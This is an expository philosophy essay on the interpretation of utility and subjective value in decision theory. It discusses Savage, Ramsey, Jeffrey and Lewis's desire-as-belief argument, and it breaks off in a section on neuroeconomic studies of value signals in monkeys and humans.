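The standard gamble works only if the agent believes the stated probabilities. In an experiment at Harvard, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people bets of five cents and adjusted the odds until people accepted the bets half the time. Davidson and colleagues imagine a Mr C. who is indifferent to a bet that pays him 25 cents if he draws a spade from a full pack and costs him five cents otherwise. We can't tell from his choice alone how much more the gain matters to him than the loss. It matters three times as much if he thinks the chance of a spade is one in four, but five times as much if he believes that spades are unlucky for him and puts the chance at one in six.

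In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both beliefs and utilities from preferences. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher at Cambridge, had sketched a similar result in 1926. Savage's agent chooses between acts. An act f gives an outcome f(s) for each state s that the world might be in. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, gives a very comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Savage's conditions on preferences between acts are roughly these:

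- The agent can rank all acts, and her ranking is transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them depends only on the other states. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and it does the same work as independence.
- Her ranking of outcomes is the same whatever event she supposes has happened, leaving aside events she is certain won't happen.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
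- She isn't indifferent between all acts.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the possible states into events so small that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not overturn her preference.

If she meets these conditions, there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that she prefers acts with a higher value of

U(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s))

where the sum runs over all the states. P is unique, and u is unique apart from its zero and unit. The idea behind P is simple. If she would rather win a prize on rain than win the same prize on heads, she must think that rain is more likely than heads.

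The theory therefore applies to most ordinary decisions, where nobody states the odds. But Savage has to assume that the agent has preferences over some strange acts, including one that gives her a miserable wet walk even if it doesn't rain. His conditions also exclude anyone who is indifferent to everything, although such a person could surely think rain more likely than snow. That makes it doubtful that beliefs *are* preferences between bets, even if such preferences usually reveal them.

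### What becomes of the rule

If utilities come from preferences, the rule "maximise expected utility" can't mean, as it seems to, that a person should prefer an option because it has the higher expected utility. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed among the common fallacies about utility the idea that a person prefers A to B because A has the higher utility. They held that we give A the higher utility because the person prefers it.

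A person's utilities already reflect any caution in how she ranks gambles, so she is indifferent between gambles with equal expected utility. Suppose four outcomes have utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0. An even chance of 3 or 0 has the same expected utility as an even chance of 2 or 1. Another fallacy is to think that a cautious person should prefer the second gamble because its range of utilities is narrower.

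Luce and Raiffa gave a similar warning about differences. Bangkok is 0.75 above Amsterdam and Cardiff is only 0.25 above Bangkok, but this doesn't mean that the traveller would be more pleased to exchange Amsterdam for Bangkok than Bangkok for Cardiff. It means only that she would give up Bangkok for a chance of Cardiff greater than three in four.

Buchak distinguishes two readings of the rule: "Given your utility function, maximise its expectation" and "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximise". For someone who thinks utility is merely a description, only the second reading makes sense, and it amounts to an instruction to have preferences that meet the conditions.

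The rule also depends on which preferences count. Many economists identify a preference with a choice, or with a disposition to choose. Davidson and colleagues preferred dispositions, because a single choice may only show that someone has changed his mind. The philosopher David Gauthier held that utility measures only *considered* preferences, which appear in both a person's behaviour and her attitudes, and which rest on adequate experience and reflection. He identified value with this measure, which makes value subjective and specific to each individual.

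Gauthier's version is easier to accept as an account of what people value. A smoker who buys cigarettes every day while sincerely wishing she didn't smoke doesn't seem to be acting on her values, and Gauthier doesn't have to say that she is. But an observer can no longer infer her utilities from her behaviour alone. He also has to find out what she thinks of her choices and how well she has considered them, so constructivism becomes less independent of psychology.

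### Consistency without reasons

The obvious objection, as with Anna's gamble, is that utilities derived from preferences can't give anyone a reason for those preferences. Someone who prefers to save a stranger's life and someone who prefers to count blades of grass can both have valid utility functions.

Constructivists reply that a theory of rational choice shouldn't provide such reasons. Dreier is attracted to the view, associated with David Hume, that reason can't determine what people should want. If so, it can require only that their preferences fit together. Davidson and colleagues compare decision theory to logic, which gives formal conditions for rational belief. Logic can't settle whether it is raining, but it rules out believing both that it is and that it isn't.

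Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that we need this interpretation if the theory is to guide choice, although he thinks a psychological one is better for describing what people do. There is a good reason to agree with him about guidance. If utility were a real quantity in the mind, such as strength of desire, we would need an argument that a rational person should maximise its average instead of, say, giving extra weight to the worst case. The theorem can't supply that argument, because it shows only that there is *some* function whose average she maximises. A constructivist doesn't need that argument and has to defend only the four conditions.

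Some theories treat utility as only a measure of preference, and preference as whatever choice reveals. According to *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that such a theory gives too little guidance, because it can't restrict choice in new situations. This is partly right. If the traveller keeps her preference about Bangkok, she must choose the 70 per cent chance of Cardiff over the gamble worth 0.65, even if she has never seen either before. But the theory also allows her to choose the other gamble and change her mind about Bangkok. And if someone offers her a week in Delhi, her earlier preferences don't determine where it ranks.

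Logic has the same limitation, since a person who dislikes the conclusion of a valid argument can give up a premise. But people usually have evidence for their premises, which often makes it unreasonable to give them up. The constructivist has nothing like evidence to support preferences. A constructivist who agrees with Hume can accept this, but anyone who thinks that some things are worth wanting will find the theory incomplete.

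### Whether real people have utilities

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that we can't even use the theorems to say what utility is. They point out that a representation can be false. A cash machine, for example, can be represented as a tireless bank clerk. Similarly, a blow to the head might give Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leave his preferences unchanged. He would then want to put Irene Adler in danger but still prefer to keep her safe. The theorem would assign him the same utilities as before, although they would no longer match what he wants.

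A constructivist can reply that this case assumes Holmes has utilities in his mind that the theorem could misrepresent, which the constructivist denies. Meacham and Weisberg therefore ask what he means by "utility". If his claim is about how strongly people actually desire things, it conflicts with the evidence. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected, which suggests that their preferences aren't transitive.

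He could make the weaker claim that people approximately maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that other theories at the same level of abstraction predict people's choices better. He could instead say only that the theorem would reveal the desires of someone who did meet the conditions. But we have no evidence about the minds of such people, because we have never met any.

The remaining option is to treat utility as a newly defined quantity. Meacham and Weisberg write it as "utility*" and judge it by Carnap's four tests. It is simple and exact, but they think it fails the tests of similarity and fruitfulness. If ordinary people break the conditions, they don't have utilities*, so the concept doesn't apply to the people whose desires we wanted to understand. Anyone who does have utilities* maximises expected utility* by definition, so telling her to do so is pointless.

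The charge of pointlessness is easier to answer. On Buchak's second reading, the advice is to have preferences that meet the conditions, which is not trivial if people regularly break them. Meacham and Weisberg object that this changes the subject, because decision theory was supposed to tell an agent which option to take. Every option maximises expected utility for some utilities and probabilities, so the advice to have *some* such functions doesn't favour any option. They add that the advice doesn't need a theorem, since it consists only of the conditions on preferences.

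That last remark underrates the theorem, which lets someone who accepts the conditions work out what they imply for complicated choices. But Meacham and Weisberg are right about similarity. People who know that cockroaches are harmless will still leave a room to avoid brushing one off a desk. We would normally say that disgust got in the way of what they wanted. If utility follows their preferences, the disgust becomes part of the utility, and we can no longer say this. The theory is a good explication of consistent preference, but not of desire.

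### Explaining a cup of tea

Most philosophers conclude that decision theory should describe mental states to explain what people do, and Okasha agrees when the theory is used descriptively. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the economists' behavioural interpretation is better even for everyday explanation.

In her main example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. A decision theorist who describes the outcomes only as "coffee" and "tea" will find her preferences inconsistent. He can't say that she is indifferent, because she would have made the same choices even if the drink she wanted had been slightly harder to find. He has to describe the outcomes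 in much more detail, for example as "drinking tea on a day with an important meeting, when there is plenty left and I'm not late".

According to Thoma, a preference between outcomes this detailed explains very little, even if it is a real mental state. If a child says she swapped one picture card for another "because I preferred it", we don't learn whether she liked the picture, needed it to complete a set or was bluffing. We explain choices well by citing more general attitudes, such as a liking for coffee or a wish to stay calm. We infer these attitudes from patterns in what people choose, and Thoma argues that the inference works just as well if "preference" refers only to choice.

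The psychological reading also excludes many people whom the theory could otherwise describe. Someone half asleep makes coffee because she likes the taste, without ever having compared "coffee on a morning with no meeting, when I'm not late" with the alternatives. Her choices may still be consistent, since she would have stopped to think if there had been a meeting, and they can also be intentional and rational. Researchers have successfully applied the theory to rats and pigeons too. A behavioural reading covers all of these cases, whatever mechanism produces the choices.

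This is a better defence of constructivism than the claim that utilities themselves explain choices. It answers part of the complaint about reasons, since the theory can help us find someone's reasons without containing them. In the cockroach case, we can also still say that disgust overcame a desire to stay, as long as we don't expect the utility function to show this.

But the explanations that Thoma recommends depend on how strong people's desires are. She can say that she rationally drinks coffee because her desire for its taste outweighs her concern about its effect on her health. One desire can outweigh another only if desires differ in strength, and a record of her choices among complete outcomes doesn't directly measure the strength of either. Thoma accepts that there may be real degrees of desire for general things such as taste and health. She denies only that these degrees are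 the utilities in a decision theorist's model.

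## Subjective value as strength of desire or judgement of goodness

When Thoma drinks tea before a meeting, she wants to stay calm more than she wants the taste of coffee. If wants have strengths, the value of an outcome might be how strongly the agent wants it. It might instead be how good she judges it to be. Both answers are forms of realism, the view that utility measures something in the agent's mind that helps to cause her preferences. Neither requires her to feel anything when the outcome arrives. The mother who insures her life can want her children to be secure, or judge that this would be good, even though she won't be alive to see it.

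A realist has to explain how anyone could measure such an attitude. Ramsey worked out a method in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey started from the theory that people do whatever they think most likely to get them what they want. He knew that this was not true in general, but he thought it close enough to the truth for considered choices, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is false but still useful. If the theory is roughly right, a person's choices between gambles are evidence of how strongly she wants things and how firmly she believes things. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, reconstructs Ramsey's method for measuring desire and belief from such choices, and supplies many of the reasons he left out.

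Choices between gambles are difficult to interpret because, as with Mr C.'s bet on a spade, they depend on both beliefs and desires. Ramsey's solution was to look for a proposition that the person believes to degree one half and doesn't care about either way. He called a proposition "ethically neutral" if the person doesn't care whether it is true, though the term has nothing to do with ethics.

Suppose Anna would rather go to a concert than a film. We offer her two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives her the concert on heads and the film on tails, and the second does the reverse. If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first gamble. If she is indifferent between them, she must believe to degree one half that the coin will land heads.

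Some propositions change what the prizes are worth, so the method needs a gamble on a proposition that the agent doesn't care about. In Elliott's example, the prizes are a puppy and a kitten, and the gamble depends on whether puppies spread disease and kittens don't. The agent wins the puppy only if puppies spread disease, so her choice partly reflects how she feels about a diseased puppy. A gamble on a coin toss avoids this problem because the toss doesn't affect the pets.

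With the coin, Ramsey could compare differences in desire. Let a, b, c and d be any four outcomes. One gamble gives a on heads and d on tails, and another gives b on heads and c on tails. If Anna is indifferent between them, then

½·v(a) + ½·v(d) = ½·v(b) + ½·v(c), and so v(a) − v(b) = v(c) − v(d)

The step from b to a therefore equals the step from d to c. To see why without the algebra, imagine that Anna holds the second gamble and swaps it for the first. On heads she gets a instead of b, and on tails she gets d instead of c. The gain and the loss are equally likely, so if she is indifferent to the swap, they must be equally large.

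Two comparisons with coin tosses are enough to build a scale with three equal steps. Anna ranks a concert above dinner with friends, dinner above a film, and a film above staying in. She is indifferent between dinner for certain and a coin toss between the concert and the film, so the step in value from dinner to the concert equals the step from the film to dinner. She is also indifferent between the film for certain and a coin toss between dinner and staying in, so the step from the film to dinner equals the step from staying in to the film. If we assign 0 to staying in and 1 to the film, dinner must be 2 and the concert 3.

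With these numbers, a coin toss between the concert and staying in has the same expected value, 1.5, as a coin toss between dinner and the film, so Anna should be indifferent between the two tosses. If she isn't, her preferences break one of Ramsey's axioms and she has no such scale.

Once we know the strength of her desires, we can measure how strongly she holds any of her other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between the film for certain and a gamble that gives her the concert if it rains tomorrow and an evening at home if it doesn't. On her scale of desire, the film is a third of the way from the evening at home to the concert, so her degree of belief in rain is one third, provided that rain doesn't affect how much she wants the concert or the evening at home.

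Jordan Howard Sobel doubted that any proposition is neutral in Ramsey's sense. He didn't care whether the American politician Dan Quayle had an even number of hairs on his head, but he would have cared if he had bet money on it. Elliott answers that Ramsey was comparing possible worlds that are alike in every other basic respect, including who pays whom. The more serious difficulty is defining "alike in every other respect". Ramsey relied on logical atomism, the doctrine that the world consists of basic facts that are independent of one another, and few philosophers now accept it. But Elliott also proves Ramsey-style theorems that don't need neutral propositions, so the objection doesn't defeat the general approach.

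None of this requires realism. A constructivist can ask Anna the same questions and write down the same numbers, but will say that the steps are equal because she is indifferent between the gambles, whereas a realist says that she is indifferent because the steps are equal. Realism does have one advantage here. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage require the agent to rank infinitely many options, and Wedgwood argues in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that no human being could have that many preferences. If utility only describes a complete ranking, a person with finitely many preferences may have no single utility function, but if it is the strength of her desires, she can have one even though her preferences are too few to reveal it.

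### Wanting something that could turn out in many ways

People mostly want things that are less specific than complete outcomes. Savage gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of an outcome. But Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that a swimmer may get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may drown. How much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp or drown.

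The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), defined the desirability of any proposition in a way that allows for this. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be possibilities of which exactly one is true. The desirability of A is then

V(A) = P(S₁ | A)·V(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A)·V(A and Sₙ)

where P(S₁ | A) is the probability of S₁ given that A is true. Suppose a swim without cramp has desirability 10, a swim with cramp has −20, and the chance of cramp for someone who swims is one in ten. The desirability of the swim is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The figure of −20 can itself be an average. If a swimmer with cramp has 99 chances in a hundred of getting ashore, which is worth −10, and one chance of drowning, which is worth −1,010, the result is −20.

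Savage suggested to Jeffrey that these numbers measure how welcome the *news* of a proposition would be. News can be welcome for what it indicates rather than what it brings about. A patient may be delighted to hear that her doctor has cancelled a follow-up appointment, since this suggests that she is well, but cancelling it herself wouldn't make her any healthier. Critics have therefore objected to Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions. Broome allows that they may be right, but thinks the theory still holds as an account of how much the agent values things.

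Jeffrey's theory also avoids some of the odd gambles that other theories need. To use Savage's method, we might have to ask someone to imagine that tomorrow's weather will be fine if a coin lands heads, although coins can't control the weather. Jeffrey combines propositions only with "or", and the agent keeps her real beliefs about how likely each one is. If she prefers A to B, and they can't both be true, then "A or B" must come between them in her ranking. This condition is much weaker than independence, but the drawback is that preferences fix Jeffrey's numbers less tightly than they fix von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

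The swim becomes less desirable if she learns that the water is cold enough to make cramp more likely. On Jeffrey's account the swim is more like a gamble than an outcome, so this does not break the requirement that the value of an outcome not depend on probabilities. Broome thinks the best candidates for outcomes are complete possible worlds, which specify every detail. Her beliefs can change the desirability of everything less specific without changing the values of these worlds. Someone who identifies subjective value with desire should therefore mean the agent's desires for complete worlds, or at least for outcomes that include everything she cares about. Nobody would report such desires in conversation, and the axioms that the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied for Jeffrey's theory leave out single worlds.

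### What makes a mental state a desire

Ramsey's method measures desires only if people have them. Functionalists explain what a desire is by what it does. On this view, a desire for a swim is whatever state, together with the belief that the lake is nearby, causes a person to go to the lake. Elliott finds an early version of this view in Ramsey, who described a degree of belief as a causal property of the belief, roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it.

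The philosopher David Lewis worked the view out in detail. According to Elliott's *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (2021), Lewis started with what everybody tacitly believes about minds, for example that people learn from their senses and do what they expect will get them what they want. He thought that a tidy version of these beliefs would look much like decision theory, with beliefs and desires that come in degrees. We then look for the physical states, presumably in the brain, whose causes and effects best fit the theory. A state that fits the description of wanting a swim to degree seven is that desire.

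Lewis defined desires by what they typically do, so a state can count as a desire even in someone in whom it doesn't have its usual effects. In the cockroach case, the person who leaves the room may be in the state that normally makes people stay, while disgust prevents it from having that effect. A functionalist, unlike a constructivist about utility, can therefore say that she acted against her strongest desire. The theory also needn't be exactly true of people, as long as it fits them better than the alternatives do.

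Economists have often distrusted mental states because nobody can observe them. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List reply that such states are as legitimate as the unobserved quantities in other sciences. A physicist who reads a temperature from a column of mercury relies on a theory of how heat expands liquids, and doesn't conclude that temperature is merely the height of the column. Ramsey had earlier written that measurement in physics also involves "a certain amount of hypothesis or fiction", and saw no reason to hold psychology to a higher standard.

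Comparing desire to temperature answers the complaint that desires are unobservable, but it doesn't show that they have measurable strengths. We trust temperature measurements partly because mercury, gas and electrical thermometers agree. Different ways of measuring desire agree less well, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found when they compared people's choices between bets with the prices they put on them.

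The functional role of desire can fix how much stronger one desire is than another, as well as which is stronger. Desires combine with beliefs to produce choices, and differences in strength affect choices between gambles. Someone might object that if a desire is whatever produces choices, we can learn only the order of desires from them. This would be right if people chose only between things they were certain to get.

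We can improve the objection, though. Ramsey's method gave Anna the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 by assuming that she averages the strengths of her desires. Suppose instead that the real strengths are 0, 1, 4 and 9, and that she takes the square root of each before averaging. She would make the same choices, so we can't tell from her choices which account is true.

A functionalist can look for the answer in the rest of the role, since desires also affect other mental states. If Anna's disappointment at missing an evening were proportional to how much she had wanted it, we could in principle tell 2 from 4. But we know from common sense only that people are more disappointed to miss what they want more, not by what ratio. Unless psychologists find such a ratio, the functionalist has to treat averaging as part of what "strength of desire" means. Desires are then still real states that cause choices,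 but their scale is partly a convention, which brings the view closer to constructivism than most realists would like.

Lewis himself thought that a person's choices and sensory evidence leave even more open. He argued that many very different combinations of beliefs and desires would fit any life history, and that we have to rule some of them out as ones nobody could have. Elliott agrees, and argues that theorems like Ramsey's and Savage's do not remove the problem, because interpreters who use them rely on a questionable way of describing choices. For example, we can see Anna buy a ticket, but which gamble she has chosen depends on what she thinks the ticket will pay.

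### Evaluations and expected goodness

Ordinary desires can also leave out much of what matters to a decision. Wedgwood points out that someone may like coffee better with cream and still choose it black on her doctor's orders. Likings can also conflict without irrationality, as when we enjoy a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is heartless. An attitude that guides rational choice has to take all these considerations into account.

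Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), therefore defines preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations". Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks bears on their value. The coffee drinker prefers her coffee black in this sense, whichever way she likes it. Wedgwood, who quotes the definition, complains that Hausman never makes clear how such an evaluation differs from a judgement that x is better. Hausman says preferences satisfy the axioms for a ranking and combine with beliefs to determine choices, but judgements of goodness could do both. His definition also doesn't settle the question of amounts, because an evaluation that only compares x with y doesn't measure how far apart they are in value.

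Wedgwood argues that if preferences are judgements of value, they can't simply be beliefs that one thing is better than another. A person can be certain that one job is only very slightly better than another, so her confidence doesn't measure how strongly she prefers it. We also can't say that she prefers whichever job she thinks is probably better. Suppose she is 51 per cent confident that job A is better by one unit of goodness, and 49 per cent confident that job B is better by a hundred. She thinks A is probably better, but B's expected advantage is 49 − 0.51, or about 48 units, so it would be foolish to take A.

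On Wedgwood's account, a rational agent should instead go by expected goodness, which weights each degree of goodness an option might have by her confidence that it has that degree. If she is equally confident that an option is good to degree 0 and to degree 10, its expected goodness is 5. Her beliefs about what is good therefore guide her directly. Wedgwood concludes that decision theory does not need preference or utility, and he welcomes this. He takes the idea that a rational agent pursues the good to be Aristotelian, and contrasts it with what he calls the neo-Humean view that she pursues whatever she happens to prefer.

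But Wedgwood also admits that a rational person can be cautious about goodness. She may prefer 100 units of some good for certain to an even chance of 201 units or none, although the gamble has an expected value of 100.5 units. So the quantity to maximise can't be any ordinary kind of goodness. Wedgwood calls it "choiceworthiness", and proposes to identify it by asking what it would have to be like for rational choice to maximise its expectation.

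If choiceworthiness is whatever a rational agent maximises on average, the advice to maximise it is as uninformative as Meacham and Weisberg thought the constructivist's advice was. Choiceworthiness also doesn't give each outcome a single number. Wedgwood considers a person who can't rank a career in the army against a career in the church. He holds that if the army offers a second post, identical except for an extra $500 a year, the better-paid post and the church are both worth choosing and the original post isn't. The church has become more choiceworthy than the original post just because a third option is available. That may be sensible for careers, but the formula for expected value needs numbers that stay the same whatever else is on offer.

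### Bernoulli's hypothesis

The natural alternative is that utility measures amounts of good, a claim Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. Here "good" can mean what is good for the agent or what she judges to be good, and only the second reading gives a theory of *subjective* value. For example, when Broome brushed his teeth too hard, he preferred something that was bad for him but that he believed was good for him.

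For the hypothesis to hold on this reading, three things have to be true:

- She prefers one gamble to another exactly when she judges it to be better.
- Her judgements about which gambles are better meet conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, including completeness and independence.
- She judges a gamble to be exactly as good as the average goodness of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

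Someone can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Suppose we have an independent measure g of how good outcomes are, and a cautious person ranks gambles by the expected value of √g. The certain 100 units score 10, and the even chance of 201 or nothing scores about 7.1, so she takes the 100. She satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions because she maximises the expectation of a quantity, but that quantity is √g, not g. An outcome with g = 100 therefore has only twice the utility of one with g = 25, although it is four times as good.

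The theorem therefore can't establish Bernoulli's hypothesis, and a defender needs a separate reason to think that caution about goodness is a mistake. She could also deny that we have any independent measure g. Calling one improvement twice as large as another would then just mean that a person would give it twice the weight in a gamble. This would make the hypothesis true by definition, but it would no longer explain why people weigh gambles as they do. Buchak, by contrast, treats caution as an attitude to risk, separate from how much the outcomes are worth.

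### Whether desire could be a belief about goodness

If a rational person wants things just as much as she thinks them good, it may not matter which of the two attitudes we call subjective value. A desire may even be a belief about what is good. Hume denied any necessary connections between beliefs and desires, and in 1988 Lewis defended him by arguing that the simplest such connection leads to a contradiction.

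Let A be any proposition, for example that Anna moves to the coast, and let G be the proposition that A is good. Lewis's "desire-as-belief" thesis is that a rational person always desires A exactly as much as she believes G:

V(A) = P(G)

Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so we have to measure desires on that scale too. Lewis also assumed that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, call this assumption Invariance. It seems to follow from Jeffrey's definition if the values of complete worlds don't change. The desirability of A is an average over the worlds in which A is true, weighted by their probabilities given A, and learning A doesn't change those probabilities.

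Suppose Anna learns that she will move. By Invariance, her desire to move stays the same. By the desire-as-belief thesis, her confidence that moving is good must then stay the same too. So the probability of G given A must equal the probability of G, which means that A and G are independent. This must be true however her beliefs change, because the thesis applies to every rational person at every time.

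Changes of belief that break the independence are easy to find. Suppose A and G are independent and each has probability one half, so their four combinations are equally likely. A completely reliable friend then tells Anna that at least one of A and G is true.

| | At first | After learning "A or G" | After then learning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and G | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A but not G | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
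| G but not A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of G | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

After the friend has spoken, the probability of G is 2/3, but its probability given A is still 1/2. According to the thesis, Anna should now desire the move to degree 2/3, but only to degree 1/2 if she then learns that she will move. Invariance forbids that change. Lewis's 1988 proof was more complicated, and he published an argument like this one in 1996.

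Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that the gap between desire and belief can be large, so it doesn't help to say that they match only roughly. If the friend had said that A and G are *not* both true, the probability of G would be 1/3 and the probability of G given A would be zero.

The result is a problem for Hume's opponents, but also for many people who think that value depends entirely on the individual. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that G could just as well be the proposition that A will satisfy Anna's own considered desires, and these people would say that she ought to want things as much as she expects them to satisfy her.

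Bradley and Stefánsson reply to Lewis that Invariance is false. Jeffrey gave a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "Anna will move or she won't", a constant desirability of zero, because it is never news. It follows that

P(A)·V(A) + P(not A)·V(not A) = 0

As A becomes certain, the second term disappears and V(A) must fall to zero. Jeffrey accepted that nobody can desire what she already believes to be true. Stefánsson also argues in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Invariance conflicts with decision theory, although Jeffrey accepted a thesis that implies Invariance.

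This is correct if desirability is news value, but it doesn't make the thesis a good account of subjective value. Suppose Anna thinks she has a 0.5 chance of a job offer, and the desirability of getting it is 10 and of missing it is −10. If the chance rises to 0.9, Jeffrey's rule changes these numbers to 2 and −18. The difference is still 20, so only the zero point has moved. If we instead keep the zero point and the values of the outcomes fixed, Invariance is true. There is good reason to keep them fixed, because choosing by expected value requires an outcome's value to be independent of its probability.

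Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep both Invariance and the thesis, and restrict what Anna can learn. They split each possible world into a part that contains the ordinary facts and a part that settles what is good. If her beliefs about the two parts are independent, learning ordinary facts never changes her beliefs about what is good, and the contradiction doesn't arise. The friend's statement causes trouble because it mixes facts and values. Bradley and List think Invariance loses its appeal when Anna's beliefs about facts and values are correlated. For example, someone who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump may hope that athletic merit depends mostly on jumping, and may change her mind if she learns that she is going to sprint well.

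The construction shows that the thesis can be consistent, but it requires an unusual independence between factual and evaluative propositions. People learn what is worth wanting largely from ordinary facts, such as what a wise aunt said or how a friend's move turned out. Bradley and List don't claim that the two kinds of proposition can always be separated, and they think the thesis is most defensible for complete descriptions of the facts. The expected-value rule needs values only for complete outcomes, so this limit matters less for subjective value than for desire in general.

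Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it assumes G is the same proposition for everyone, whatever they believe. If "moving is good" means something like "I approve of moving", which proposition it expresses depends on the speaker's state of mind. When Anna's beliefs change, G can then change too, so that her degree of belief in G still equals the strength of her desire. Lewis had seen this possibility and thought it too easy, since we can nearly always find *some* proposition that she believes to the same degree as she desires A. The proposal also seems to imply that people never disagree about what is good, because each is talking about his own approval. Hájek and Pettit answer that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval is a sign that somebody has made a mistake, so they have something to argue about.

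Their reply fits the requirement that subjective value belong to the agent. But if "good" means "I approve", Anna's belief that moving is good is a belief about an attitude she already has. Her value is then the approval, and her belief is only about that approval. The proposal keeps the equation but gives up the idea that made it interesting, that desires might come from beliefs about goodness.

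A simpler fault of the desire-as-belief thesis is that it allows only two levels of goodness. If Anna is certain that a walk would be mildly good and half certain that moving would be wonderful, the thesis implies that she should want the walk twice as much as the move. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces it with the thesis that a rational person desires something to a degree equal to its expected goodness. If the walk is good to degree 1, and the move is equally likely to be good to degree 10 or 0, she should want the move five times as much as the walk. He argues that this thesis is consistent with decision theory and that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept it.

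Lewis's proof suggests how to state such a thesis consistently. He noted that desire-as-belief is equivalent to the pair of equations V(A) = P(G | A) and P(G | A) = P(G), and that only the second leads to contradiction. In the table, the probability of G given A is one half in every column. So Anna's desire to move could match her confidence that moving is good *on the supposition that she moves*. With more than two levels of goodness, it would match the expected goodness of the world given that she moves. This expectation has the same form as Jeffrey's average, with goodness as the value of each complete world, so no contradiction can arise.

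The equation still leaves open whether Anna wants things because she thinks them good or thinks them good because she wants them. It also applies only to rational people. Bradley and Stefánsson remark that ordinary weakness of will would refute it as a claim about everyone. A smoker may be sure that it would be best to quit, yet want a cigarette more than she wants to quit. We need the strength of her desires to predict what she will do, but her judgement of what is best would be a better basis for advising her, and the two would be represented by different numbers.

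## Subjective value as a signal in the brain

Choices alone can't settle how strong a person's desires are, so neuroeconomists, who combine neuroscience with economics and psychology, hope to learn more by measuring brain activity. Many of them hold that subjective value is recordable neural activity that represents all the options on one scale before the agent chooses. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher defended this "common currency" hypothesis in *The root of all value* (2012). They pooled imaging studies of several kinds of reward and found overlapping activity in and around one region at the front of the brain.

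The hypothesis is a form of realism, but it goes further than realism about desire because it specifies a mechanism. When Anna chooses between an apple and an orange, her neurons are supposed to encode a number for each, and she takes the fruit with the larger number. The economist Milton Friedman thought economics could do without any such claim. He compared people making choices to a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he understood geometry, as Hayden and Niv (2021) recall in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. Neuroeconomists, by contrast, think the brain really does encode these values. The signal need not be a feeling, because "subjective value" in this field refers to what someone chooses and not to how pleasant she consciously finds it, as *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (2021) explains.

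### Monkeys choosing between juices

The best-known recordings come from Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*. They recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts. They inferred the value of each juice from the monkeys' choices. For example, if a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three times as much to it as a drop of apple.

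According to Washington University in St. Louis, where Padoa-Schioppa now has his laboratory, these experiments found three groups of cells. Suppose the same monkey chooses two drops of grape juice, worth six units, over four drops of apple juice, worth four. "Offer value" cells for grape respond to the grape offer's value of six, and those for apple respond to the apple offer's value of four. "Chosen value" cells respond to the value of the juice the monkey takes, which is also six, while "chosen juice" cells indicate only that it took grape. The chosen value cells are the best evidence for a common scale, because they should respond just as strongly when the monkey takes six drops of apple, also worth six units.

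Hayden and Niv point out that most cells in the region show no relationship to value, and that some fire less as value rises. They suspect that some cells that seem to encode value actually encode *which* option is present. If an experiment uses only three options, and a cell responds differently to each, its responses can fall in six possible orders. About one such cell in six would therefore match the order of value by chance, and another one in six would match the reverse order. The juice experiments are less open to this objection because they varied the amounts, so a cell's responses had to match the order of many more offers.

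### Delayed money

In *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007), Kable and Glimcher looked for a similar signal in people. Participants chose repeatedly between $20 immediately and a larger sum later, which ranged from $20.25 to $110 with delays from six hours to 180 days. Kable and Glimcher used choices from three earlier sessions to estimate how steeply each person discounted the future. The estimates fitted the formula

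SV = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the sum of money, D is the delay in days, and k is larger for less patient people. Ten of the twelve participants had stable values of k over a period of one to six months, and only those ten went into the scanner.

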